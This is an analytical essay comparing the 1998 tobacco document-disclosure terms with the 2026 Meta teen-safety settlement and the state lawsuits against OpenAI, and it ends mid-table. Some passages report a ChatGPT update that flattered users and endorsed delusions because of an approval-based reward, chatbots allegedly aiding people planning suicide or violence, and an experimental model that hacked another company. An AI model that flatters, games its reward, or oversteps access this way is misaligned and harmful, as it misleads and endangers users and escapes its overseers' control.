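By August 2026 no single official archive held the social media documents. Some were exhibits in the federal case, others were in state court files, and Congress and news organisations had copies of Haugen's material. The law firm Lieff Cabraser hosts the school districts' brief on its website. The UCSF Industry Documents Library does not list social media among the industries it covers.

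Campaigners have compiled the closest thing to a catalogue. After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence* announced the website, which lists 31 internal Meta studies from leaks and lawsuits. Haidt founded After Babel, so the catalogue's backers have a strong view of what the studies mean. They say that in one experiment Meta's own researchers "concluded that social media causes harm to mental health". If they mean Mercury, that summary is too confident, because Mercury was a one-week pilot and Meta's staff disputed its meaning.

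The catalogue is useful for finding studies, but it can't show how typical they are. Whistleblowers and plaintiffs' lawyers had reason to pick out the damaging ones, and Meta may have others that found no harm or some benefit. Researchers can search the tobacco archive for such studies, but outsiders usually have only the pages of Meta's documents that somebody chose to release.

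## August 2026: what the orders against Meta require it to disclose

On 26 August 2026, the day after the Oakland jury saw the chat about lawyers' edits to Instagram research, Judge Gonzalez Rogers entered a consent judgment between Meta and 29 states. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the attached settlement agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, which will receive up to $17.1 billion, and that Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion.

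Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Most of the agreement covers how Instagram and Facebook treat users under 18. It sets a default limit of two hours a day, blocks the apps overnight and hides the number of likes. A smaller part requires Meta to disclose information, mainly to the states.

PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the judge signed the consent judgment on the same day the parties requested it. The legal test is not demanding. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026), a court should enter a consent judgment that is "fair, reasonable and equitable" and does not violate the law or public policy. The terms must also fall within the general scope of the lawsuit. The states had accused Meta of misleading the public about the risks of its apps, so a duty to publish its research on those risks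 would probably have met this test. But the judge could only approve or reject the deal, and could not add a term the two sides had left out.

The settlement also ended a trial that had opened on 18 August and was due to last through October, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). The trial had been the most likely way for the public to see the documents that the states had planned to show the jury in September and October.

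### The independent auditor

Meta and a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on an independent auditor to check whether the company is complying. MLex describes the auditor as central to enforcing the settlement.

The auditor can question Meta's staff, examine its systems and read any internal documents and messages that aren't privileged. It can also use raw data to redo the company's calculations, but the researchers who rechecked Philip Morris's additive tests had only the printed averages to work with. If Meta tells the auditor that few teenagers see posts about self-harm, the auditor can do its own count, for example of only 13-year-olds or only users who saw such posts every day.

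The auditor also sets or approves the measurements that Meta has to meet, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design*, and this may matter as much as access to the data. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) says that Meta must respond to 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. If the auditor measured only response times, Meta might score well even if it rejected most of the reports. Checking what happened to the reported posts as well would show whether the reporting system worked.

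If the auditor finds a serious failing, which the agreement calls a material weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it. The auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding, but the auditor can take its concerns directly to the attorneys general, who can ask the court to enforce the judgment.

The auditor will write five final reports, one a year. The states must keep the full reports confidential, but the public will get an executive summary. When the work is finished, the auditor must return or destroy Meta's materials, much as plaintiffs' lawyers must under an ordinary protective order. After that, nobody outside the company will have the evidence behind the reports. This is a loss because UCSF found the gaps in the tobacco companies' websites only by comparing the sites with a second collection.

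Meta (2026) says that most of the terms last ten years but that the auditor will review compliance for only the first five. A feature that Meta changed in the seventh year would get no annual audit unless the states arranged one themselves.

The auditor has no right to privileged documents. The states got the full text of the chat about the lawyers' edits only because a judge overruled Meta's claim of privilege. If lawyers edit next year's slides for Instagram's managers, Meta could make the same claim to the auditor, who can't overrule it.

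### Duties to study teenagers

The agreement requires Meta to keep doing internal research on its teenage users. In its announcement, the company promises to regularly evaluate how often teenagers have potentially harmful experiences on its apps. The slides that the lawyers edited in 2023 contained figures of this kind. Meta also promises to use research and outside experts to improve its safety work.

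The tobacco settlement didn't require companies to keep doing research, so a company could protect itself by doing less. Under the new agreement, Meta can't avoid an awkward subject by ending all its research on teenagers, but it still has considerable freedom to choose what to ask and how.

But the research duties do not require Meta to publish anything. This matters because the Knight-Georgetown Institute's criticism of the settlement relies on internal Meta data made public through the lawsuits. The agreement lets teenagers switch to a feed not personalised by an algorithm, and Meta must remind them of the option four times a year. The institute expects this to achieve little because, according to the internal data, fewer than 2 per cent of users had adopted some of the company's safety tools, and parents supervised fewer than 1 per cent of young American users' accounts through the app.

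Outsiders could make that argument within days of the settlement because the old figures were public. If only 1 per cent of teenagers had switched to the new feed by 2028, Meta would know, and the auditor and the states could know too. Parents and researchers would find out only if the figure appeared in the executive summary or Meta released it.

The judgment also forbids Meta from making false, misleading or deceptive statements about its safety features. The auditor makes this ban easier to enforce. If Meta told parents that most teenagers were using the new controls, the auditor could check the claim against company data that a journalist wouldn't have, and alert the attorneys general.

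Another set of duties will generate new research on age. Within a year Meta must be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart, using a system that meets numerical accuracy standards. Meta needs children's data to build a model that detects children under 13, and using that data could expose the company to privacy claims. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* reports that the attorneys general gave up their child-privacy claims over that data, and that Meta's duty to build and test a prototype of the model depends on this release.

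The test results will matter to many people besides the states. An error rate of 1 per cent among 100 million adults would put a million of them under rules meant for teenagers. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement would test how well such systems perform and how companies deal with their mistakes. Other companies and lawmakers could learn a lot from the results if they could see them.

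### The documents from the lawsuit

The agreement's accountability section and general provisions do not require Meta to publish the documents it handed over in the case. If Meta had agreed to post them within 180 days, as the cigarette makers did in 1998, the public could have expected the full MYST study, with its drafts and survey questions, by February 2027. Instead, people can read the parts that lawyers have quoted in unsealed filings or shown to a jury.

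Individuals and school districts still have thousands of cases pending against social media companies. More of the companies' internal research will probably become public piece by piece, when a judge unseals a filing or a case reaches trial.

California and North Carolina had already negotiated detailed disclosure terms with Juul, and Massachusetts had negotiated one with McKinsey. All three states joined the Meta agreement, so the states can't have left out a disclosure term because they had no example to follow.

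The most likely explanation is that the term would have harmed Meta much more than it harmed the cigarette makers. Most of the tobacco files were already public when the cigarette makers settled, but most of Meta's documents are still confidential, and releasing them would have let every plaintiff with a pending case use them. Meta was also in a position to refuse, unlike Purdue, which was bankrupt. The states did get product changes that Meta had resisted for years, and may have decided these were worth more than an archive.

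Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute makes a general version of this defence in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026), where he writes that neither side gets everything it wants from a settlement and that advocacy groups are rarely satisfied. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the states went without the documents in particular.

Texas has its own contract with Meta, which could have different terms on documents. The terms reported by The Texas Tribune (2026) are about the product, including stricter age checks and a daily two-hour limit. FOX 26 Houston's *Meta to pay Texas over $1 billion, overhaul teen features* describes a ten-year framework and quotes the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, on safety features. These details don't show whether Texas obtained a right to publish anything.

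### The promised research foundation

Meta also announced that the agreement will establish an independent social media research foundation, and that Meta will give the foundation "consented user data" for research on teenagers' well-being. Scientific American reported that there would be a foundation as well.

The filed multistate agreement has no such term. Meta announced the Texas and multistate deals as one agreement with 52 attorneys general, so the promise might be in the Texas contract or in a separate document. A state can enforce a term of the consent judgment in court but might not be able to enforce a promise made only in a press release.

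The announcement also does not say who will run the foundation, how much money it will have, or which researchers can apply. It does not say whether Meta can reject a project, or whether the foundation can publish results that Meta dislikes.

"Consented user data" presumably means data from people who have agreed to share it. Requiring consent protects their privacy but can distort the results. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 teenagers have a serious problem controlling their use of Instagram. If 20 per cent of the other teenagers agree to take part but only 5 per cent of those with the problem do, the foundation will have data from 18,000 teenagers without the problem and 500 with it. A researcher would estimate that about 2.7 per cent of teenagers have the problem, when the true figure is 10 per cent. The estimate could instead be too high if teenagers with the problem were more likely to agree.

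Researchers can reduce this bias if they know how the participants differ from everyone else, but they would need Meta to tell them. With the company's help, they could also run a full version of Project Mercury with teenagers on Instagram, which could provide stronger evidence about harm than most of the internal studies in the lawsuits.

Even a generous foundation would not make up for the missing disclosure term. User data can help show how Instagram affects teenagers, but not what Meta's managers already believed about those effects or why they cancelled a study. That kind of evidence decided the government's fraud case against the tobacco companies.

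### New Mexico's court order

New Mexico did not join the settlement. It had taken Meta to trial on its own, and in March 2026 a jury awarded it $375 million. In early August, a court there ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harm to young people, according to a Tech Policy Press headline. The two sums total $942 million, which is consistent with the Knight-Georgetown Institute's figure of nearly $1 billion.

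The court also ordered changes to Facebook and Instagram. Some resemble those in the multistate settlement, but the New Mexico order focuses on child sexual exploitation and also covers AI chatbot features, which the multistate settlement does not. The multistate auditor may inspect only what it needs to judge whether Meta is following the settlement, so it would probably have no right to see any research Meta did on how teenagers use its chatbots.

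Because the order was litigated, the judge did not need Meta's consent to any of its terms. But winning at trial does not guarantee disclosure. Judge Kessler, for example, refused to open all the tobacco companies' health files.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's account of the New Mexico order mentions no duty to publish research or litigation documents. The account is only two sentences long, so the omission is weak evidence that the order imposes no such duty.

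### The 1998 and 2026 terms compared

| | National tobacco agreement, 1998 | Multistate Meta agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Past documents | Companies had to post what they had produced in the states' lawsuits and several older cases | No duty to publish in the accountability or general provisions |
| Future documents and data | Companies had to post what they produced in later smoking lawsuits, usually within 45 days | Auditor can inspect current documents, systems and raw data |
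| New research | No duty to do any | Meta must keep studying teenage users but need not publish the results |
| Audience | Anyone with internet access | Auditor and states; the public gets a summary |
| Duration | Until 30 June 2010, but archives could keep copies permanently | Five annual reports; most product rules last ten years |
| Privilege | Companies could withhold whatever they still claimed was privileged | Auditor can see only documents that are not privileged |
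| Host | Company websites, with copies for the attorneys general's association | None; the auditor must return or destroy Meta's materials |

The 2026 orders give the attorneys general far more access than the 1998 settlement did, but they give the public much less. The Meta auditor returns every year, whether or not anyone suspects a breach. Under the 1998 settlement, the states had to suspect a breach before they could inspect a tobacco company's records.

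There is a good case for the new design. Publishing raw data about millions of teenagers would be irresponsible, and a full description of how Meta detects suspicious adults would help those adults avoid detection. An auditor can examine both, and can also act sooner. The first Juul documents to reach the public described decisions that were by then at least four years old. If the auditor finds a serious fault in the overnight block, Meta has to plan a correction while the same teenagers are still using the app.

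Confidentiality may also make the company more forthcoming. Defence lawyers make this argument for protective orders in discovery, and it is at least as strong for an auditor who returns every year and depends on the staff's cooperation.

However, these reasons do not justify withholding entire reports from the public. The auditor could remove personal data and security details and publish its methods, main figures and the faults it found. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that parents "won't be able to decide for themselves" whether the platform is safe enough. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, says that the settlement brings "real transparency". It does for his office, but how much parents learn depends on how much the auditor puts in the summary.

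Another advantage of the tobacco archive was that thousands of people could use it and correct one another. The Meta auditor will be a single team that the company helps choose. If the team picks a poor measurement or overlooks a problem, the states may notice, but they will have fewer specialists than universities do, and outside scientists won't have the evidence they need to object.

Arturo Béjar, a former child safety leader at Meta who testified at the trial, wants outsiders to measure the harm itself. He told Bansal and Hendrix that the level of harm "cannot be what Meta says it is". The auditor could do much of what he asks, since it controls the measurements and has the raw data. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a group that campaigns against the tech industry's influence on children, expects the auditor to check whether the protections are "actually effective". But the Knight-Georgetown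 Institute considers it an open question whether the auditor will have enough access and independence. It also points out that the states will have to do the enforcing because the public will get only summaries.

The public record from the lawsuits has already shaped opinion of the deal. James Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, says "devastating evidence that was emerging in the trial" helped push Meta to settle. The Open Markets Institute's *Statement on Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement* (2026) says the trial made clear that Meta knew about harms and concealed them. No jury decided that in this case, and Meta denies it. A full archive would let readers test the claim against the studies neither side chose to show in court.

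### Whether rivals would have to disclose anything

Meta will pay about $5 billion of the money, and tighten its limits on teenagers, if competing platforms take on equivalent duties and make comparable payments. Bansal and Hendrix name these platforms as TikTok, YouTube and Snap, while Meta's announcement mentions only TikTok and YouTube. The companies could meet these conditions by settling, by coming under new laws or by complying voluntarily and verifiably.

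Meta describes the conditions as a one-hour daily limit, an overnight block, age checks and money. They do not include an auditor with access to internal documents, a duty to study teenagers or a contribution to the research foundation. The agreement could spread time limits across the industry without requiring companies to disclose any more of their research. By contrast, the 1998 disclosure clauses bound the four largest cigarette makers from the start.

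Two other clauses could change what Meta itself has to disclose. If Meta accepts stricter terms from one of the states, the others get the same terms within 30 days, so a new disclosure requirement might spread to all of them. But if a state gives a competitor a more favourable deal over comparable claims, the state has to adjust its arrangement with Meta to match. If a state let TikTok settle without an auditor, for example, Meta could argue that it should not need one either.

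## Late 2026: would a tobacco-style disclosure term work for AI and other technology companies?

On 14 October 2026, seven weeks after Meta settled with the states, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separately in their own courts, but that the states share lawyers and their complaints share much of their wording. They accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped or failed to discourage people planning suicide or violence. They also say the company collected children's data without proper consent. OpenAI answered that it has parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users, according to Xinhua's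 *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

Florida had already sued OpenAI in June. California and Oregon followed in November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026; Campbell, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*, 2026). Texas has also sued (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*), bringing the total to at least twelve states. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also reports dozens of private suits, many of which a California state court is handling together. Kentucky was the first state to sue over any chatbot, and it sued a smaller company, Character.AI (Bloomberg Government, *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, 2026).

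### What the plaintiffs know so far

Florida accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI learned in early 2024 that Google was about to release a new model, then moved the launch of its own model, GPT-4o, to the day before Google's and cut months of safety testing to one week. Florida says that Sam Altman, the chief executive, overruled staff who wanted more time.

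Most of this comes from news reports and former employees. Other details come from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which jurors heard extracts from a co-founder's diary and a former director testified about "a culture of lying". Florida also quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes. But the factual part of the complaint cites no unpublished OpenAI study of how ChatGPT affects its users. If such studies exist, the state will have to get them through discovery.

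Private plaintiffs need the same evidence. Tech Justice Law, a group that represents many of them, sued OpenAI on behalf of Jacob Irwin, who spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities. The group alleges that OpenAI cut testing short and released ChatGPT without a warning, knowing that the chatbot would cause depression and psychosis in some users (Tech Justice Law (2025)). In October 2026 the group announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law (2026)).

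A woman is suing OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and the company has replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence makes OpenAI's internal research more important, because even if the company could not have known what one user planned, an internal study could show that it knew how often ChatGPT helped people who were planning violence.

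A group of attorneys general started asking for such material in June, when New York's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for documents. Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026) reports that the subpoena covers OpenAI's methods of keeping users engaged, handling of health data, activities related to minors and older people, models and internal policies. In August, 15 states also demanded information about an experimental OpenAI model that had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)).

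So far the public has learned more about chatbots from leaks. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to a dozen AI companies about leaked Meta documents that allowed the company's assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025)). The documents show Meta's policy but not any research into its effects.

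No publicly reported settlement or judgment over a chatbot requires a company to publish its internal research. Character.AI has settled (Stan 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*), but the January 2026 court filings announcing the settlements with families did not give the terms. Florida asks for damages, penalties and changes to the product, but not for the release of documents. The states could still ask for documents to be made public during settlement talks. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, compared the states' cooperation to the opioid cases when he announced his suit (Opsahl 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*), and several opioid cases ended with public archives.

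### Private conversations in the data

Research on a chatbot may contain a lot of private information about its users, because the evidence includes what they typed about their health, marriages and debts. Tobacco companies' memos seldom contained such information about customers.

A copyright case shows how judges have handled this. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI in federal court in New York and wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence of how it used their articles. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. That duty ended in September. In November she ordered the company to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with names and other identifying details removed.

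OpenAI objected that more than 99.99 per cent of the chat logs had nothing to do with the case, and offered to search the sample and produce only the relevant ones. Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026. He found that the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order gave users enough protection.

The publishers' lawyers could therefore see the conversations despite the privacy concerns, partly because the public would not see them. That is a reason not to put the conversations in an open archive. Removing names would not be enough to protect users' privacy. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name, and reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. People often tell a chatbot much more than they type into a search box.

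Screening the conversations one by one would also be expensive. At UCSF's price of 35 to 75 cents a page, 20 million conversations would cost $7 million to $15 million, even if each filled only one page.

A disclosure term can exclude users' conversations. A company can publish its questionnaire, method and results for groups large enough that no individual can be identified. Most of what the public knows about Meta's studies comes from group-level percentages and slides.

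Readers could no longer check how the company classified the conversations. Suppose its researchers counted users as emotionally dependent only if they wrote "I love you" to the chatbot. The published rate would be far too low, and only someone with the original text could find out. Letting approved researchers read a sample in a secure room, without copying it, would preserve much of that check.

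### Trade secrets and dangerous findings

A study of a chatbot's effects may also reveal how the company trained it, so an AI company could claim in good faith that almost every experiment is confidential. The 1998 settlement exempted anything a company claimed was confidential, and the same exemption would cover far too much AI research.

The McKinsey judgment is a better model because it excluded opioid sales tactics from its definition of a trade secret. A disclosure term for chatbots could likewise exclude findings about users' health and safety from its definition, while letting the company black out technical details that a competitor could copy.

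Sometimes a harmful finding is about the training method itself, and a company that wanted to hide it could call the method a trade secret. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that endorsed users' harmful and delusional statements. According to *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* by theinnovationattorney, a legal newsletter, OpenAI attributed this to a reward based on users' approval, which had weakened the model's main controls on accuracy. OpenAI published that explanation, so it evidently thought it could describe the fault without giving away too much.

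Some findings would be dangerous to disclose. For example, the record of a test of whether a model will help someone build a weapon includes any questions that got it to help. The new lawsuits involve similar research, since Iowa has a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Xinhua reports that some of the states' demands would restrict self-improving models unless the company can show that they are aligned with human values. OpenAI could hardly show that without producing its most sensitive tests.

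A company can often publish a test result without the method that produced it. For example, it could disclose a risk by reporting that the model gave usable instructions in 12 of 200 attempts, while keeping the 12 successful prompts secret. This works less well before the company has fixed the fault, because attackers can infer from the number alone that the model is worth trying. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. A disclosure term for AI companies could allow a similar delay, although some weaknesses in AI models have no complete repair.

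### Products that change every month

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April. It withdrew its faulty GPT-4o update after only four days. If OpenAI had handed over a study of that update in a lawsuit on the day the update came out, a 45-day deadline like the one in 1998 might have meant that the public saw the study almost six weeks after the update was gone. In practice, discovery would add months or years.

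Disclosure this late can still prove what the company knew when it made a public claim, but it cannot warn the people who used the product. Old studies also stay relevant when the same fault returns. For example, OpenAI retired several versions of GPT-4o in February 2026, ten months after the bad update, and again gave the model's tendency to flatter users as the reason.

Rapid change also weakens the case for secrecy. Judge Kessler made the cigarette companies reconsider their trade secret claims every three years. Three years before GPT-5.4, OpenAI's newest model was GPT-4. Three-year-old technical details are probably worth much less to a competitor than new ones, so a term for AI companies could require them to review their trade secret claims every year.

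### Experiments, code and deleted messages

Minnesota's lawyers mostly read paper documents, but a technology company may make an important decision without anyone writing a memo. For example, an engineer gives version A of a chatbot to half of a group of users and version B to the other half. A dashboard shows that users with version B return more often, and the company adopts that version. To understand what happened, an outsider needs the experiment's settings, the definition of "return" and the underlying data. If a disclosure term covers only ordinary documents, the outsider might get only a screenshot of the dashboard.

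Lawyers can fix part of this by defining "documents" to include experiment records, database queries and test results. UCSF similarly advises collecting original spreadsheets. The model itself is harder to cover, because a researcher who wants to know how GPT-4o responded to delusional users needs to run it, which is impossible if the company has deleted it. The settlement would have to require the company to keep a copy and let approved outsiders test it on the company's computers.

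Courts have some experience with such arrangements. In the copyright case, OpenAI let the publishers' experts search its training data on isolated machines. In November 2024, after the publishers' side had spent more than 150 hours on the search, OpenAI engineers accidentally erased the search data on one machine. They recovered much of it, but without the folder names and structure that made it useful. An outside researcher would need a separate copy of the results in case the company's copy was lost, just as archivists needed their own copy of the tobacco files.

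Staff messages often explain an experiment better than the final report, but companies can set them to disappear. Google's internal chat deleted many messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned the history on, and Google left that choice to employees even after plaintiffs had sued. In March 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had failed to preserve evidence in a case about its app store. He later allowed jurors to assume that the missing chats would have hurt the company, and they found against Google. Judge Amit Mehta criticised the same practice in 2024 in the government's case over Google's search engine, but he imposed no penalty because a penalty would not have changed his ruling that Google had broken the law.

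In another example, the Federal Trade Commission has accused Amazon executives, including founder Jeff Bezos, of using disappearing messages on the app Signal while the agency was investigating the company.

A disclosure term can't bring back a deleted message. Under the federal rules, a judge can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic evidence would have hurt a company's case only if the company meant to deprive the other side of it. The duty to keep messages usually begins when a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit. OpenAI passed that point long ago for ChatGPT, but a young company that nobody has threatened to sue can often delete its messages lawfully. McKinsey's duty to keep email and instant messages for five years would be worth copying, though it would protect only messages written after the settlement.

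### Would companies stop studying harm?

Suppose an AI company suspects that its chatbot makes lonely people lonelier. If it runs an experiment that confirms this, a plaintiff's lawyer can show the result to a jury as proof that the company knew, and the jury may add punitive damages. If the company never runs the experiment, plaintiffs have to prove the harm with outside data, which are usually much worse. A disclosure term makes the study even riskier for the company, because reporters, investors and every future plaintiff can read it.

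Companies use these studies to improve their products, so if they respond to a disclosure term by doing less research, users lose the chance to read it and may also lose some of those improvements. The slides that Meta's lawyers edited in 2023 still led to new protections for teenagers, according to a design director.

Florida's suit illustrates why a company might fear publishing research on its products. The state cites a four-week experiment in which people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. Florida calls it an MIT Media Lab study, but OpenAI researchers helped design and publish it, and it is the kind of research that critics want. The study randomly assigned 981 people to different types of voice and conversation, but participants chose how long to talk, so the result cannot show that heavy use made anyone lonely. Florida does not mention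 this limit. A cautious lawyer at OpenAI could reasonably question whether the company should take part in another study.

Meta's conduct after the 2021 Haugen leak is the best evidence that exposure discourages research. In September 2025, current and former employees gave Congress documents about the company's virtual reality work. They said Meta had changed its rules for research on children, harassment and other sensitive subjects about six weeks after Haugen's disclosures. The company suggested that researchers involve lawyers, so that privilege would protect their communications, or describe their findings more vaguely. One of them, former researcher Jason Sattizahn, told a Senate subcommittee that Meta had restricted and erased evidence of harm to children. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues in its virtual reality division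 since the start of 2022.

Meta also broke up its Responsible Innovation team in 2022. The team had about two dozen engineers, ethicists and others who looked for possible harms in new products. The company said most of them would do similar work elsewhere at Meta. It was about to cut thousands of jobs across the business, so the breakup is weak evidence that it acted out of fear of exposure.

Meta continued to study teenagers after the leak. It surveyed clinicians in 2022, and by July 2023 its staff had detailed figures on the harmful content that teenagers saw. Nobody has published a reliable count of Meta's studies before and after the leak. The evidence suggests that Meta became more guarded about what it studied and wrote down, but does not show how much useful research it abandoned.

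The cigarette makers also avoided some research, but Reynolds closed its mouse laboratory long before any archive existed. A company can fear legal discovery, leaks or an unfavourable result without a disclosure term, so the relevant question is how much the term would add to that fear.

Requiring a company to release studies it has already finished gives it very little extra reason to avoid research, because nobody can cancel those studies. The company might worry that other plaintiffs will one day demand a similar release, but it already expects to have to hand over documents in discovery. A continuing duty to publish new studies is much more likely to discourage research.

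Avoiding research also carries legal risk. Florida accuses OpenAI of failing to test ChatGPT adequately, and repeatedly alleges that the company "knew or should have known" of the harm. A company that did no research could lose on that claim. But a jury may punish a company less for failing to test than for hiding a result.

Three kinds of rule could reduce the incentive to stop:

- **A duty to do research.** Meta has accepted one for its teenage users, though a company with such a duty can still ask easy questions or use samples too small to find a problem.
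- **Protection for honest studies.** Since 2005, a federal law has let hospitals send analyses of medical errors to special safety organisations and generally keep those analyses out of lawsuits. Patients can still obtain their own medical records.
- **Disclosure to a regulator.** The Food and Drug Administration can demand tobacco companies' health research without suing them. For chemicals, federal law requires companies to report evidence of a substantial risk promptly.

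Hospital-style protection would be dangerous for AI if it covered too much. Reynolds sent scientific reports through its lawyers to keep them out of court, and a broad privilege would let companies do the same without the lawyers. Federal appeals courts have been reluctant to recognise a general privilege for companies' reviews of their own conduct. A narrower rule could stop plaintiffs from using a study as proof of malice if the company sent it to a regulator within 30 days and acted on the findings. Plaintiffs could still use the study to show that the product caused harm.

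A requirement to report to a regulator works only if the regulator enforces it. In 2005 the chemical company DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle claims that it had failed to report what it knew about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. This included data from 1981 suggesting that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to her baby. The government learned of the 1981 data more than twenty years late, from a lawyer who was suing DuPont.

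### What a judge can order

A judge who finds that an AI company deceived the public can order it to stop, but an order to publish its research is harder to justify because the remedy has to fit the violation. In the tobacco case, the racketeering law allowed Kessler only to prevent future fraud, so she refused to open all the companies' health files. *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) explains that many of the states suing OpenAI rely on consumer protection laws. Each state has its own rules on remedies.

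Florida and California also call OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, a continuing harm to the community (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)). A judge who agrees can order a company to remove the harm. The states could argue that secrecy about known risks is part of that harm, but that argument is untested for chatbots.

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make a company speak. In 2024 the federal appeals court in San Francisco blocked parts of two California laws that required companies to express opinions on contested subjects. One made social media companies report how they handled subjects such as hate speech, and the other made online services assess whether children might see harmful content. An order to publish an existing study would require less of a company, but the company would certainly cite these rulings to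 challenge it.

The other limit is that trade secrets can count as property, which the government may not take without compensation. In 2002 the federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. The challengers included Philip Morris, which had waived its constitutional objections to the national settlement four years earlier, but not its objections to other laws.

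A judge can also loosen a protective order, as the Minnesota court did for the tobacco indexes, but this affects only material that plaintiffs already have.

A company can agree to more in a settlement entered as a consent judgment than a court could order after a trial, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1986 in a case about Cleveland firefighters. A settlement also avoids years of appeals, so a disclosure term is more likely to come from a settlement than from a trial.

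OpenAI has reasons to settle. It is preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors dislike unresolved lawsuits. Stan reports that courts have refused to apply Section 230, one of social media companies' main defences, to chatbots. But releasing its studies would help dozens of private plaintiffs, and a similar concern probably explains why Meta's settlement left documents out. The states are also less united than they were against Meta, which 42 attorneys general sued in 2023.

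A delayed release, like the one for the Juul founders' documents, might make a deal easier to reach. An AI company could agree to publish its studies once most of the private suits had ended. If even one of the twelve states won such a term, everyone would be able to read the documents.

### Two laws that do not wait for a lawsuit

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, shows that the project concerns a serious risk to society, and explains how the data will stay secure. The company has 15 days to ask for changes if it cannot provide the data, or if access would endanger security or trade secrets. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025 and include the results of experiments on new features as an example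 of data researchers can request.

This could produce better science than a litigation archive, because researchers can choose their own questions and may be able to study a product while people still use it. But they get data rather than executives' emails, so they may learn that a feature harms people without learning whether the company knew. Another limit is that the law covers a chatbot only if it is one of the kinds of service the law regulates.

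California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. As enacted, it makes the largest of them publish their safety procedures and, with each new model, a summary of their tests for catastrophic risk. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

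The law is much faster than discovery, and it bars retaliation against employees who report certain dangers. But it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A study showing that a chatbot makes a million users slightly lonelier would fall outside that definition. Companies also write the summaries themselves, so the public can't easily check what they left out.

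### One study of 10,000 users

Suppose a chatbot company studies 10,000 adults for four weeks. It gives 5,000 its usual chatbot and the other 5,000 a version that flatters them less. At the end, 400 people in the first group (8 per cent) say they could not cope without the chatbot, compared with 300 in the second (6 per cent). The margin of error on the two-point difference is about one point, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But people use the less flattering version 5 per cent less each day, and the company decides not to adopt it.

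The study ends on 1 March 2027. A state gets it through discovery in September 2027, under a protective order, and settles with the company on 1 March 2028. If the company has 180 days to publish, as the cigarette makers did, the deadline is 28 August 2028, almost eighteen months after the study ended.

Under the exact wording of the 1998 agreement, the company could withhold nearly all of the study by claiming it was confidential business information. A stronger term could use parts of the later settlements. It would exclude findings about users' health from the definition of a trade secret, require a public log of everything withheld, and give an outside arbiter 90 days after the deadline to settle disputes. It could also make the company review its trade secret claims every year.

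| Part of the study | What happens under the stronger term | When |
|---|---|---|
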